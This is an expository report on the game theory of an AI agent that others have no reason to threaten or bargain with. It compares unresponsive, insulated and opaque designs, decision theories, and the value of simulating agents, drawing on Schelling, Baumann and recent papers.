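# Designing an AI that other agents have no strategic reason to consider

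## What it would mean for others to leave an agent out of their calculations

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A firm setting a price or a government answering an ultimatum has to predict what others will do, and those others are usually trying to predict what it will do. A designer might try to build an AI system that others could leave out of this kind of reasoning, so that nobody would bother to pressure, deceive or bargain with it. Part of the interest in this idea comes from writers on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a very large scale. One of them, Tobias Baumann, argues in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that threats between agents belong among these risks, because threateners sometimes carry out their threats. An agent that nobody had reason to threaten would remove one source of such harm.

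The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The kicker needs to know the rock's mass, how firmly it sits in the ground and how steep the slope is, but has to allow for the person dodging, hitting back or guessing the plan beforehand. Choices like kicking the rock are "parametric", meaning that the chooser works out what to do given fixed features of the world. For other agents, an AI they had no strategic reason to consider would be more like the rock than the person.

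### Players, policies and threats

A *player* is anyone whose choices help determine the outcome. A player's *policy* is a rule for what it does in each situation it may meet, and its *payoff* is a number measuring how well an outcome serves its goals. A *best response* is a policy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) defines a *Nash equilibrium* as a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others.

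A *commitment* is a binding and visible restriction on one's own future actions. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the example of a person who escapes an unwanted invitation by arranging an earlier engagement or, failing that, by deliberately catching cold. A *threat* is a conditional plan by one player, the threatener, to harm another, the target. Carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, and the threatener adopts it only to change the target's behaviour. Schelling distinguishes the two by saying that an ordinary commitment fixes what a player will do, while a threat fixes how the player will react to what someone else does.

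### Alice's threat against Bob

In Baumann's example, Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value money linearly, so each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, also by Baumann, works out how much each of them ends up with, which a small table can show with Alice's money first and Bob's second.

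| | Bob pays if threatened | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens, and presses if he refuses | $11,000 / $9,000 | $9,500 / $0 |
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 / $10,000 | $10,000 / $10,000 |

Alice's best response is to threaten Bob if he would pay and to leave him alone if he would refuse. Bob does better to pay if Alice is certain to press the button unless he pays, and his policy makes no difference to him if she makes no threat. The table therefore has two equilibria, one where Alice threatens and Bob pays, and one where Bob would refuse and Alice makes no threat. The payoffs don't determine which one occurs. Baumann reaches the same impasse when he imagines two agents that can read each other's source code. Alice might hold back because she foresees that Bob would refuse, but it is just as plausible that Alice binds herself to press the button and that Bob pays because he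 foresees this.

The top row of the table also assumes that Alice has made her threat credible, even though pressing the button after Bob has refused would cost her $500 and bring her nothing. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, treats this inherent implausibility as the threatener's main problem. He lists four ways to overcome it: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear (or be) irrational.

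Baumann proposes three ratios as rules of thumb for how favourable the payoffs are to Alice. The first divides the $1,000 she stands to gain by the $500 she stands to lose, which gives 2. The second divides the $1,000 Bob loses by paying by the further $9,000 he loses if he refuses and Alice follows through, which gives about 0.11. The third divides the damage the button does to Bob by the damage it does to Alice, which gives 20. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the first and third ratios are above 1 and the second is below 1, and all three conditions hold here.

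Schelling would dispute the last of them, because he thinks a threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener. If a man at breakfast threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast, what matters is whether you believe he has left himself no choice, just as if he had threatened to throw his eggs. Schelling does allow that the harm to the threatener matters if the target might ignore even a fully committed threat. That seems the better way to read the example of Alice and Bob. Alice's $500 matters because Bob might refuse, and it would matter just as much if Bob had less to lose.

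### The links that put Bob in Alice's plans

Alice has a reason to think about Bob because four things are all true. Each of the three AI designs people have considered makes one of them false.

| Link | In the example | Design that cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's action affects Alice | His payment is worth $1,000 to her | None of the three |
| Bob's action depends on Alice's | He pays because she threatens | Unresponsive agent |
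| Alice's action affects Bob | The button costs him $10,000 | Insulated agent |
| Alice can predict Bob | She expects him to pay | Opaque agent |

An *unresponsive agent* is one whose actions do not depend on what other agents do, demand or plan. An unresponsive Bob keeps his money whatever Alice says, so she cannot reach the cell in which she collects $1,000. He might do this through resolve, or equally because he cannot understand the demand. In another of Schelling's examples, a gunman holds up twenty men, who cannot talk him into surrender if he understands only a foreign language.

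An *insulated agent* is one whose goals are met equally well whatever others do. If Bob did not care about money, pressing the button would not harm him, and he would have no reason to pay to prevent it. Baumann's third ratio would fall from 20 to zero.

An *opaque agent* is one whose policy others cannot read, simulate or predict. If Bob is opaque, Alice still has her button and he still has his money, but she cannot forecast whether he will pay. This removes him from her calculations less completely than it seems to, because she can still guess how likely he is to pay. If she correctly puts the chance above one in three, the threat is profitable on average.

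The remaining link is how much Alice values what Bob does. In Baumann's example, Bob has a PhD instead of money, and Alice has a button that annuls the degree and erases his memory of it. She can hurt him badly but cannot extort him, because he has nothing she wants. An AI whose actions mattered to nobody would be safe from extortion in the same way, but nobody would have a reason to build it.

Schelling had already asked, as a question for game theory, what it is about the information, communication or incentives of "dogs, idiots, small children, fanatics and martyrs" that makes them immune to threats. The links suggest that the answer differs from case to case. For example, a dog does not understand the demand, so its behaviour cannot depend on it, while a martyr does not count the harm as a loss.

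People usually protect themselves differently, by being able to hit back. In *Factors of extortion scenarios* Bob gets a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to use it whenever she uses hers, she faces the same situation as if her button cost her $2,500 and him $11,000. Her ratio of gain to loss drops from 2 to 0.4, so the threat looks much less attractive. But Bob now figures more in other people's plans than he did before. Alice has a reason to disable his button. And because deterrence works through Bob's responses, anyone who can trigger a response can try to use it, so an enemy of Alice's has a reason to fake an attack by her and let Bob do the damage.

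### Two senses of absence

An agent is *strategically absent in the weak sense* if nobody gains by trying to change its behaviour. Others may still plan around it. To state this formally, take any other player and hold fixed what everyone else does. Let *s* be something this player might do, *r*(*s*) the agent's reaction to it, and *a*₀ what the agent does if nobody tries to sway it. Let *U* be the player's payoff, on average where the reaction is uncertain. The agent is absent in the weak sense if, for every such player,

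max over *s* of *U*(*s*, *r*(*s*)) ≤ max over *s* of *U*(*s*, *a*₀).

An agent passes this test if the player can do no better when the agent reacts than when its behaviour is fixed. A Bob who pays fails, since Alice can get $11,000 by influencing him and only $10,000 otherwise. If Bob refuses, he passes, because the most Alice can get is $10,000 in either case. The test compares what Alice would actually gain, so an Alice who wrongly believes Bob would pay may still threaten him.

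An agent is *strategically absent in the strong sense* if others would choose exactly the same actions if it did not exist. Write *G* for the situation with the agent in it, *G* − *X* for the same situation without the agent, and *A*ⱼ for what player *j* does. The condition is that, for every other player *j*,

*A*ⱼ(*G*) = *A*ⱼ(*G* − *X*).

When players act in their own interest, the strong sense nearly always implies the weak sense, because a player who could gain by pressuring the agent would act differently if the agent were absent. The exception is a player whose ordinary conduct already happens to sway the agent in that player's favor.

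In the example, a Bob who refuses is absent in both senses, because Alice keeps her $10,000 and makes no threat whether or not he exists. The two senses differ once an agent does anything that matters to other people. A rock in the road, which can stand for any player whose action is fixed, is absent in the weak sense because drivers gain nothing by threatening or flattering it. But it is not absent in the strong sense, because they steer around it and would drive straight on if it were not there.

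The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with numbers, in which a traveller can cross a river by a nearby bridge under a cliff, with a 10% chance of being crushed by a falling rock, or hike for a day to a safe bridge. If he hikes, he loses a day because of the rocks, but he never has to consider what they expect him to do. Another bridge is full of cobras, which bite with probability 20%. The encyclopedia treats them like the rocks because they don't take the traveller's plans into account when they act. By the weak definition, though, cobras and rocks may differ, because if a cobra retreats from a stick, the traveller gains by carrying one. Others can therefore have a reason to influence an agent even if it doesn't reason strategically.

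Computer scientists who draw games as diagrams of decisions and chance events make a related distinction. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates Koller and Milch's definition, in which one decision *strategically relies* on another if changing the policy at the second can stop an optimal rule for the first from being optimal. When Alice and Bob each settle on a policy at the outset, their choices rely on each other. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) adds a counterpart for chance events, which are *probabilistically relevant* to a decision if the best rule for that decision depends on their odds. The falling rocks are relevant to the traveller in this way, and an agent with a fixed policy would be too. Other players need to know what the agent does but have nothing to gain by arguing with it.

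### The null player

The nearest established idea to the strong sense comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might divide the proceeds. Each possible group *S* has a worth *v*(*S*). A player *i* is a *null player* if adding *i* never changes a group's worth, which *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025) writes as *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S*) for every group *S* that does not contain *i*. *Probabilistic values for simplicial complexes* (2020) uses *dummy player* for a player who adds exactly their own worth to any group *T* they join, so that *v*(*T* ∪ *i*) = *v*(*T*) + *v*(*i*). A null player is thus a dummy player who is worth nothing alone, though some writers use the two names interchangeably.

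Applied to Alice and Bob, the idea measures what the members of a group could do, rather than strategic absence. Suppose a group's worth is the money it can guarantee itself whatever outsiders do. Alice alone can guarantee $10,000, Bob alone can guarantee nothing because Alice may press the button, and together they can guarantee $20,000. Bob adds $10,000 to Alice's worth, so he is neither null nor a dummy. Without the button, he can guarantee $10,000 alone and adds exactly that to Alice's worth, so he is a dummy. None of these figures depends on whether Bob is disposed to pay, but strategic absence depends on what an agent will do and whether anyone can change it.

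A condition called Null Player Out comes closer. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) explains that a rule for dividing the proceeds meets this condition if everyone else's share stays the same when a null player leaves. The standard rules satisfy it. But the condition concerns shares, not actions, and it leaves out players who affect groups they do not belong to. *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities* (2024) covers games with such outside effects and includes an example of a player who matters only through them. The rock in the road is that kind of player, because it contributes to nobody's project and gets in the way of several. The same paper points out that a null player may stop being null when somebody else leaves the game. An AI could likewise be irrelevant among one set of neighbours and matter a good deal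 among another.

"Strategically absent" is not a standard term. This report uses working definitions to compare designs: for both senses of that term, for "unresponsive," "opaque" and "insulated" agents, and for "rock," meaning a player with a fixed action. "Policy," "best response," "Nash equilibrium," "strategic reliance" and "null player" are established terms, and the definition of a threat closely follows Schelling's.

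### Threats, warnings, offers and plain malice

That definition has to exclude several things that look like threats. Suppose destroying Bob's money earned Alice $500 instead of costing her $500, and she would refrain only if he paid her. She would want to press the button if he did not pay, so telling him this would only inform him. Schelling calls this a *warning*. A householder who tells a trespasser she will call the police is giving a warning, since she would want to call them anyway, but if she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat. A policy of refusing to give in to threats may deter Alice from making any, because carrying them out would cost her money, but it gives her no reason to give up something she wants to do anyway.

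In an *offer* of trade, by Baumann's definition, both parties change what they do in a way that leaves each better off than the default, meaning what would have happened without the deal. Extortion leaves the target worse off than the default unless he hands something over. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the conditions for extortion. Surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter and worse than the default for the victim. Carrying out the threat must also leave the victim worse off than the default, and it must be worse for the extorter than either backing down or never having started. Alice's threat meets all these conditions. A buyer who says he will walk away unless the price comes down is also using pressure, but if he leaves, the seller is no worse off than if the buyer had never come in. These distinctions depend on what counts as the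 default, which in practice is often what is in dispute.

Offers depend on the same conditions as threats. If Alice offered Bob $1,000 to paint her house, the offer would make sense only because his work matters to her, her money matters to him, and she can expect him to respond. A design that removes one of these conditions removes the reason to make offers as well as threats.

An agent may also do *harm for its own sake*. If Alice hates Bob enough to spend $500 on ruining him, she is not trying to get him to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* gives the example "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you", which is conditional and frightening but gives the hearer nothing to do about it. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that people who expect punishment whatever they do have no reason to behave differently,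 so a threat works only together with a promise to hold back if they comply. To threaten Bob effectively, Alice has to convince him both that she will press the button if he refuses and that she will leave it alone if he pays. If she simply wants to hurt him, she needs no such promise, and his refusal to respond does nothing to stop her. Of the three designs, only insulation would help him then, by making him indifferent to losing his money.

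Anyone proposing a strategically absent AI therefore has to answer three questions. Could an agent coherently pursue goals in a world full of other agents while disregarding them, or while having goals they cannot affect? Would it still be useful to the people who built it, who also rely on it responding to what they do? And would the design keep others from targeting the agent, including those who misjudge it, those who mean to harm it anyway, and those who committed to a threat before learning what kind of agent it was?

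## The case for an agent that never responds to others

If nothing Alice does can change Bob's behaviour, threatening him can cost her $500 but can't earn her anything. This protects Bob even if he is weak, not clever and unable to hit back. Schelling thought the point applied widely, and that someone facing a threat may be better off without things people usually regard as strengths, such as good communications, full information, control of his own assets or even his reason. He suggests that a man could evade extortion by drugging his brain, conspicuously isolating himself, legally tying up his assets, or breaking the hand he signs cheques with.

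### People who cannot hear, obey or afford to obey

Some of Schelling's examples concern people whom a message cannot reach. A business that hires an agency to collect its debts can still press its debtors, but it no longer hears their pleas or threats. Being unreachable therefore helps the side making a demand as well as the side resisting one. A witness in protective custody may well guess that someone will hurt him for giving the wrong testimony, but he is safe from intimidation because nobody can tell him which testimony they want.

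For this protection to work, the threatener has to know about it. If he wrongly thinks his message has arrived, he may commit himself to the threat, fail to get what he wants and then carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off. Schelling therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to show that no messages are getting through by moving constantly, catching nobody's eye and not blushing at the jeers. He takes the opposite case from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, in which a prisoner's sister would have been safer if her brother's captor, Angelo, had never known who she was. Angelo means to kill the prisoner but has no reason to torture him. When the sister comes to plead for her brother, Angelo finds that he wants something from her, which gives him a reason to threaten torture.

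Other people hear the demand but cannot meet it. Some trucks carry signs stating that the driver does not control the alarm or locks, and a time lock on a bank vault prevents the staff from opening it on demand. Schelling also repeats an unofficial report that, when the US Treasury froze Communist Chinese assets during the Korean War, it knowingly included some that belonged to non-Communists, so that nobody could extort money from them by threatening their relatives in China.

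The secret ballot works differently, because a voter can vote as a threatener demands but can't prove that he did. Both know that any punishment would be unrelated to how he actually voted, so the threat has no purpose. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be mandatory, because if the law let a voter reveal his vote, a threatener could order him to do so.

Finally, a person may be able to comply but face a penalty for doing so. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Schelling thinks such a law need not have been cruel, because a penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims if it is severe and certain enough. In Bob's case, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $10,000, so the penalty would have to be worse for him than losing another $9,000.

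Schelling adds in a footnote that a blackmailer may have ways around the penalty. Suppose it is as bad for Bob as losing $9,500. If Alice cuts her demand from $1,000 to $400, paying costs Bob $9,900 in total, and he is again better off paying. If the penalty is a fine, she can also offer to pay it for him, which makes sense whenever what he gives her is worth more to her than the fine. A penalty of $10,000 or more would rule out even the smallest demand for money. But if Alice wanted something worth far more to her than to Bob, such as a password, she could still gain by paying his fine.

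In all these cases the protection has to exist before the threatener commits himself. Schelling recommends genuine ignorance, obstinacy or disbelief as possibly the best defences, because they are more convincing than pretence, but he warns that it does no good to be "out of town, when the messenger arrives with the committed threat." A threatener who commits after the target has bound himself to refuse only ensures that both of them suffer, and so does a target who refuses to yield after the threatener has committed.

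### How often Bob can afford to pay

Bob can discourage Alice without refusing every time. Suppose he pays with probability *p*, Alice knows *p*, and she always presses the button if he refuses. She gains $1,000 when he pays and loses $500 when he doesn't, so the threat earns her on average

1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*) = 1,500*p* − 500

dollars. This is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/3. If Bob pays one time in four, for example, Alice loses $125 on average by threatening him. He is then strategically absent in the weak sense even though he sometimes gives in.

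More generally, if Alice gains *g* when Bob pays and loses *c* when he refuses, the threat is profitable only if the probability *p* that he pays is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). This threshold varies a lot from case to case.

| Situation | Alice's gain if Bob pays | Alice's average loss if he refuses | Threat profitable if Bob pays more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1,000 | $500 | 33% |
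| She demands $5,000 | $5,000 | $500 | 9% |
| She carries out only half her threats | $1,000 | $250 | 20% |
| Bob can destroy $2,000 of her money in return | $1,000 | $2,500 | 71% |

Bob might want to pay sometimes because he may be threatened anyway, for example by an Alice who has misjudged him. That threat costs him $10,000 if he always refuses, but $7,000 on average if he pays one time in three. To do this safely, he has to know roughly what Alice stands to gain and lose, and he has to pay less often as her demands grow. If she only ever bluffs, she loses nothing when he refuses, so any chance that he will pay makes the threat worth trying. A Bob who never pays is protected in every row of the table without having to estimate anything, which is a good reason to prefer complete unresponsiveness if Alice's costs are hard to judge.

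The same reasoning applies to lopsided bargains. In the ultimatum game, a Proposer suggests how to split $10 and a Responder either accepts the split or leaves both of them with nothing. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, from an online reference work, describes an informal suggestion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for a Responder who thinks $5 each is fair. The Responder accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability

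(5/(10 − *q*))^1.01.

The Responder accepts a $4 offer 83% of the time. The Proposer then expects about $4.98, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. The Responder still expects $3.32, whereas refusing outright would leave both with nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* considers a rock with "$9" painted on it, meaning a Proposer who demands $9 whatever happens. This Proposer gets $9 from a Responder who accepts any offer, but a little under $5 on average from one who refuses at random in this way.

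### The argument from the rock

Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has also argued for refusing threats by comparing a rational agent with a rock. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2025, quotes his argument at length to dispute it. He argues that an agent can copy a rock's behaviour with almost no effort, so if its ability to respond to others leaves it worse off than a rock would be, it should behave like the rock. He makes an exception for an opponent who wants to punish particular ways of making decisions and will accept a loss to do so.

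He illustrates this with a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary game, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third option, Nuke, and both players lose 100 if either chooses it. Yudkowsky's statement gives no numbers for the other outcomes, so the table below uses those from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in Arbital. Alice's payoff comes first.

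| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 | −100 / −100 |
| Alice defects | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 | −100 / −100 |
| Alice nukes | −100 / −100 | −100 / −100 | −100 / −100 |

Suppose Alice announces that she will defect if Bob cooperates and nuke if he does anything else. If Bob believes her and responds to the threat, he cooperates because he would rather get 0 than −100. Alice then gets 3, her best possible result.

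If Bob is replaced with a rock that always defects, Alice gets 0 if she cooperates, 1 if she defects and −100 if she nukes, so she defects and the rock gets 1. She has no reason to adopt the conditional policy, because its only purpose was to make Bob cooperate, and no policy can make the rock cooperate. The rock does better than Bob, although Bob could do everything the rock could and more. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent should not give itself the capacity to give in to threats of this kind, though he thinks it should still be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides.

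The result depends on what the rock does. A rock that always cooperates gets 0, because Alice's best response is to defect. It is just as immune to pressure as the other rock, but Alice can exploit it without applying any. A designer who wanted an unresponsive agent would therefore have to choose its fixed behaviour carefully, since other agents will choose their best response to it.

The threat in this game is also much easier to make unprofitable than the one in the original example. Alice gains 2 if Bob gives way, since she gets 3 instead of the 1 she would get from mutual defection. If he doesn't give way, she loses 101. By the formula above, the threat is profitable only if he gives way more than 101/103 of the time, or about 98%, so resisting just one such threat in twenty would be enough to make them unprofitable. A threatener who would lose a great deal by carrying out a threat must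 be almost certain that the target will yield, but one who would lose little can profit even if the target usually refuses.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that Alice can tell what Bob's policy is, either because both players are programs that can read each other's source code or because they are political actors with a record of doing what they say. The source-code setting comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which used mathematical logic to construct programs that can achieve mutual cooperation but never cooperate with an opponent that defects. If Alice can't tell that Bob ignores threats, his policy does not stop her from threatening him.

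Bob's policy also has to be in place before Alice commits to hers. If she has already bound herself to nuke anyone who fails to cooperate, the rock gets −100 and a Bob who gives way gets 0, so responding is better. The payoffs don't guarantee that Bob will settle his policy first, and a threatener could try to be the unresponsive one instead.

The third assumption is that Alice threatens people for what she expects to gain from them, not out of malice. Even then, she might expect gains outside this one game. The LessWrong poster, for instance, replies that a threatener could occasionally attack a rock to keep other victims convinced that surrender is their best option.

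### Refusing without a prior commitment

Bob would find it hard to behave like a rock if he decided what to do only after Alice had threatened him. She has committed herself by then, and paying costs him less than refusing. *Causal decision theory* tells an agent to choose the action with the best physical consequences, and so it tells him to pay. In symbols, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises

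Σ *U*(*o*) · P(*o* | do(*a*)),

where *o* is a possible outcome, *U*(*o*) is its value to the agent and do(*a*) means bringing *a* about while leaving alone everything that *a* does not cause. Alice's earlier decision to threaten him is one of the things left alone. If she knows that Bob reasons in this way, she can count on being paid.

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. This doesn't help Bob either. On the reference page *ultimatum game*, an evidential agent accepts an offer of $1 because it already knows the offer, so refusing would not be evidence of a better one. Similarly, once Bob knows that Alice has threatened him, refusing is not evidence that she has left him alone.

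*Logical decision theory* is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set out one member of the family, and Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defended it in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Arbital's general formula makes the agent choose a whole policy. If *Q* is the agent's decision procedure, *s* is what it observes and π is a policy, the agent does

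*Q*(*s*) = [the π that maximises Σ *U*(*o*) · P(*o*, supposing that *Q* outputs π)](*s*).

The agent finds the policy with the best overall results and then does what that policy prescribes for its present situation. If Alice decides whether to threaten Bob by predicting what his procedure will output, then supposing a different output also means supposing a different prediction. If the procedure outputs "pay if threatened", Alice foresees this and threatens him, and he ends up with $9,000. If it outputs "refuse if threatened", she foresees that and leaves him alone, and he keeps $10,000. Bob therefore adopts the policy of refusing. He still refuses if a threat arrives anyway, because his policy prescribes it.

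The theory does not favour stubbornness in general. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a traveller is dying in the desert when a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. A causal decision theorist would see no reason to pay once safely in town, and the driver can tell, so he leaves the traveller behind. A logical decision theorist pays, because the driver only rescues people whose procedure leads them to pay. She gives $1,000 to the driver and withholds it from Alice because, in both cases, she does better if others predict she will act that way.

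How well this protects Bob depends on how accurately Alice predicts him. Suppose she is right with probability *a*, whichever policy he has, and threatens him exactly when she expects him to pay. If Bob refuses threats, he keeps his $10,000 when she is right and loses it all when she is wrong, so he expects $10,000*a*. If he pays, he has $9,000 when she is right and $10,000 when she is wrong, so he expects $10,000 − $1,000*a*. Refusing is better only if *a* is greater than 10/11, or about 91%. Below that level, Bob should pay according to the same theory. The threshold is high because a mistaken threat costs him ten times as much as giving in would.

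Supporters of logical decision theory see an advantage in the fact that an agent following it needs no help keeping to its policy. Arbital describes a causal decision theorist about to face a predictor that rewards people for leaving money behind. He would pay $10 beforehand for a gunman to make sure he leaves it, then another $10 to send the gunman away once the predictor has gone. A logical decision theorist would pay neither fee, because she never wants her later self to choose differently than it will. She can in principle rely on her own reasoning, whereas Schelling's potential victims need a law, a lock or a broken hand. Visible commitments are still useful in practice, according to Arbital, since other people may not know which procedure an agent follows.

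Many philosophers would say that this misdescribes what is rational. On their view, it may be better to be the kind of person who refuses, but once Alice has made her threat, the rational thing is still to pay. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he thinks the theory is wrong. He writes that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and that the editors rejected it. The dispute may matter less to someone designing an AI, who can choose a policy in advance by asking which one leads to the best results. A causal decision theorist could also choose to build an agent that refuses threats.

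A more serious problem for this purpose is that logical decision theorists don't yet have a general method for working out what would follow if a procedure gave an output other than its actual one. They can do it in special cases, by adding the output as a premise in a formal proof or by including the procedure in a causal diagram. Even where they can do the calculation, refusing is not always Bob's best choice under the formula.

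Suppose Alice examines how Bob will choose his policy and arranges to press the button unless that policy is to pay. A policy of refusing then leaves him with nothing and a policy of paying leaves him with $9,000, so the formula tells him to pay. Arbital concedes in its discussion of the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma that the formula resists a threatener who gives up when she foresees a refusal, but that a cleverer one can still blackmail an agent that follows it. Arbital holds that a prudent agent should refuse such demands anyway, or at least refuse often enough that the threatener expects no gain, which in Bob's case means paying at most one time in three. According to Arbital, nobody has yet derived that behaviour from a general theory of rational choice.

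## The case for an agent that others cannot predict

Alice can tailor a threat to the way Bob makes decisions only if she can see how he makes them. If he is opaque, she can't pick the threat that works best against him in particular.

Suppose Bob has a private limit, equally likely to be any sum between $0 and $10,000, and pays any demand up to that limit. If Alice can read the limit, she demands exactly that much and collects $5,000 on average. If she can't, her best demand is $4,750, which Bob pays 52.5% of the time. She loses $500 whenever he refuses, so her expected profit is about $2,256. Hiding the limit cuts Alice's profit by more than half, but it also raises Bob's average loss from $5,000 to about $7,244, because he loses everything whenever the demand is above his limit. In this example, being unpredictable would protect Bob only if it made Alice stop making threats altogether.

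### What foresight is worth to Alice

The best argument for opacity is that it can protect agents that sometimes give in. Suppose Bob pays one time in four. If Alice knows only this frequency, she has no reason to threaten him, because it is below the one-in-three threshold. If she can predict what he will do each time, she threatens him only when he is going to pay. She then earns an average of $250 per occasion and never has to press the button.

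Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give a formula for the value of this kind of foresight. Let π(*b*) be the probability that Bob does *b*, and let *U*(*a*, *b*) be Alice's payoff if she does *a*. Foresight is then worth

Σ π(*b*) · max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *b*) − max over *a* of Σ π(*b*) · *U*(*a*, *b*),

where both sums run over Bob's possible actions. The first term is what Alice gets if she learns Bob's action before choosing her own, and the second is what she gets if she knows only the probabilities. In the original example the formula gives these figures.

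| Chance that Bob pays | Alice's gain knowing only the chance | Alice's gain if she foresees his answer | Value of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 (no threat) | $0 | $0 |
| 25% | $0 (no threat) | $250 | $250 |
| 33% | $0 (breaks even) | $333 | $333 |
| 60% | $400 | $600 | $200 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

Bob's randomised policy therefore protects him only if Alice can't predict the outcome of each draw. If he never paid, he wouldn't need to be unpredictable, because Alice couldn't profit from knowing that he would refuse.

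### Four sources of opacity

The simplest way to make Bob unpredictable is secrecy. The developer can withhold Bob's code and keep outsiders from testing him. The secrecy lasts until somebody leaks the code or finds a way to test him. Even before then, Alice can reason about what the developer probably wanted.

Randomisation can protect an agent even if everyone has read its code, but only if the random draw happens after they inspect it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors. If the robot chooses its move with a random number generator that opponents can't predict, those who analyse it learn only that each move has a one-in-three chance, which doesn't help them. But if its owner picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that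 always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, opponents who analyse the chosen robot learn exactly what it will do.

A third source of unpredictability is computational difficulty. Bob's code may be public but so large or convoluted that predicting what he will do takes a lot of computation. The 2024 paper notes that an owner on hostile terms with the other player might obfuscate the design for this reason. According to the table, if Bob pays a quarter of the time and predicting his answer costs Alice more than $250, she won't bother.

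Finally, Bob's behaviour may be too irregular for Alice to model from what she has seen of it. But what she has seen could also mislead her into threatening him. If Bob pays a quarter of the time and has faced three threats, there is a 16% chance that he paid at least twice, which would make him look well worth threatening. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies games in which one player sees only a limited sample of another's behaviour. The small sample makes the other player's commitment more valuable in some of these games and worthless in others.

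### When being simulated helps

An agent that needs other people's trust often does better if they can predict it. In the 2023 paper's main example, a customer with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI invest it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes her savings as well as the profit. Since the company would do better by defecting, she keeps her money in the bank.

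Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to run the AI in an isolated test environment and learn what it will do. In the cooperative equilibrium, she runs the test five times in six and trusts the AI without testing it the rest of the time, while the AI defects 7% of the time. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

A cheaper test doesn't lead her to test more often, because she has to test just often enough that the company gains equally from cooperating and defecting, and the company's payoffs don't depend on what the test costs her. Instead, the AI defects one percentage point more often for every $1,000 added to the price of the test. Each such increase also reduces her gain by $1,250, until it reaches zero at a price of $20,000. Above that price she refuses to deal with the company, and it gets nothing. A company in this position can therefore be somewhat hard to predict,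 but it loses all its business if it becomes too unpredictable.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation makes better outcomes possible for both players in a broad class of trust games, provided it takes few enough resources. They also show that being simulated never helps a player when one player's gain is always the other's loss, and that in other games simulation can hurt both players. In one of their examples, two partners could build a successful business, after which one of them would put its profit in an account with a four-letter password. The other partner would steal the money if it could predict the password, so the first partner refuses to start the business.

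Threats are a mixed case. If somebody pays Alice to simulate Bob, so that she always does, being simulated helps him. He can refuse to pay, knowing that she will see it, so the equilibrium in which she threatens and he pays disappears. But if simulation costs her anything, that equilibrium returns. Alice has no reason to spend money checking when she is sure that Bob will pay, and he has no reason to refuse because he knows she won't check. The model also assumes that Alice always makes her best response to what she sees, so it excludes an Alice who commits to threatening Bob whatever she finds.

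The 2024 paper covers the case where simulation reveals only an agent's probabilities. In a trust game where each side gains $20,000 from cooperation, the company now has a reason to make its AI cooperate only five times in six, the lowest rate at which a customer who has already tested it would still invest. At that rate she only breaks even on the investment, so the cost of the test would leave her with a loss. She therefore doesn't test the AI, and without testing it she doesn't trust it. Cooperation becomes possible again if she can also invest on safer but less profitable terms, because the company then has to keep the rate at about 88% to stop her from switching to them.

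The partner with the password is better off if the other partner can learn only the probabilities. The other partner then learns that the password is random but not what it is, and the business can go ahead. The same limit protects a Bob who pays one time in four, since Alice can't tell when he will give in.

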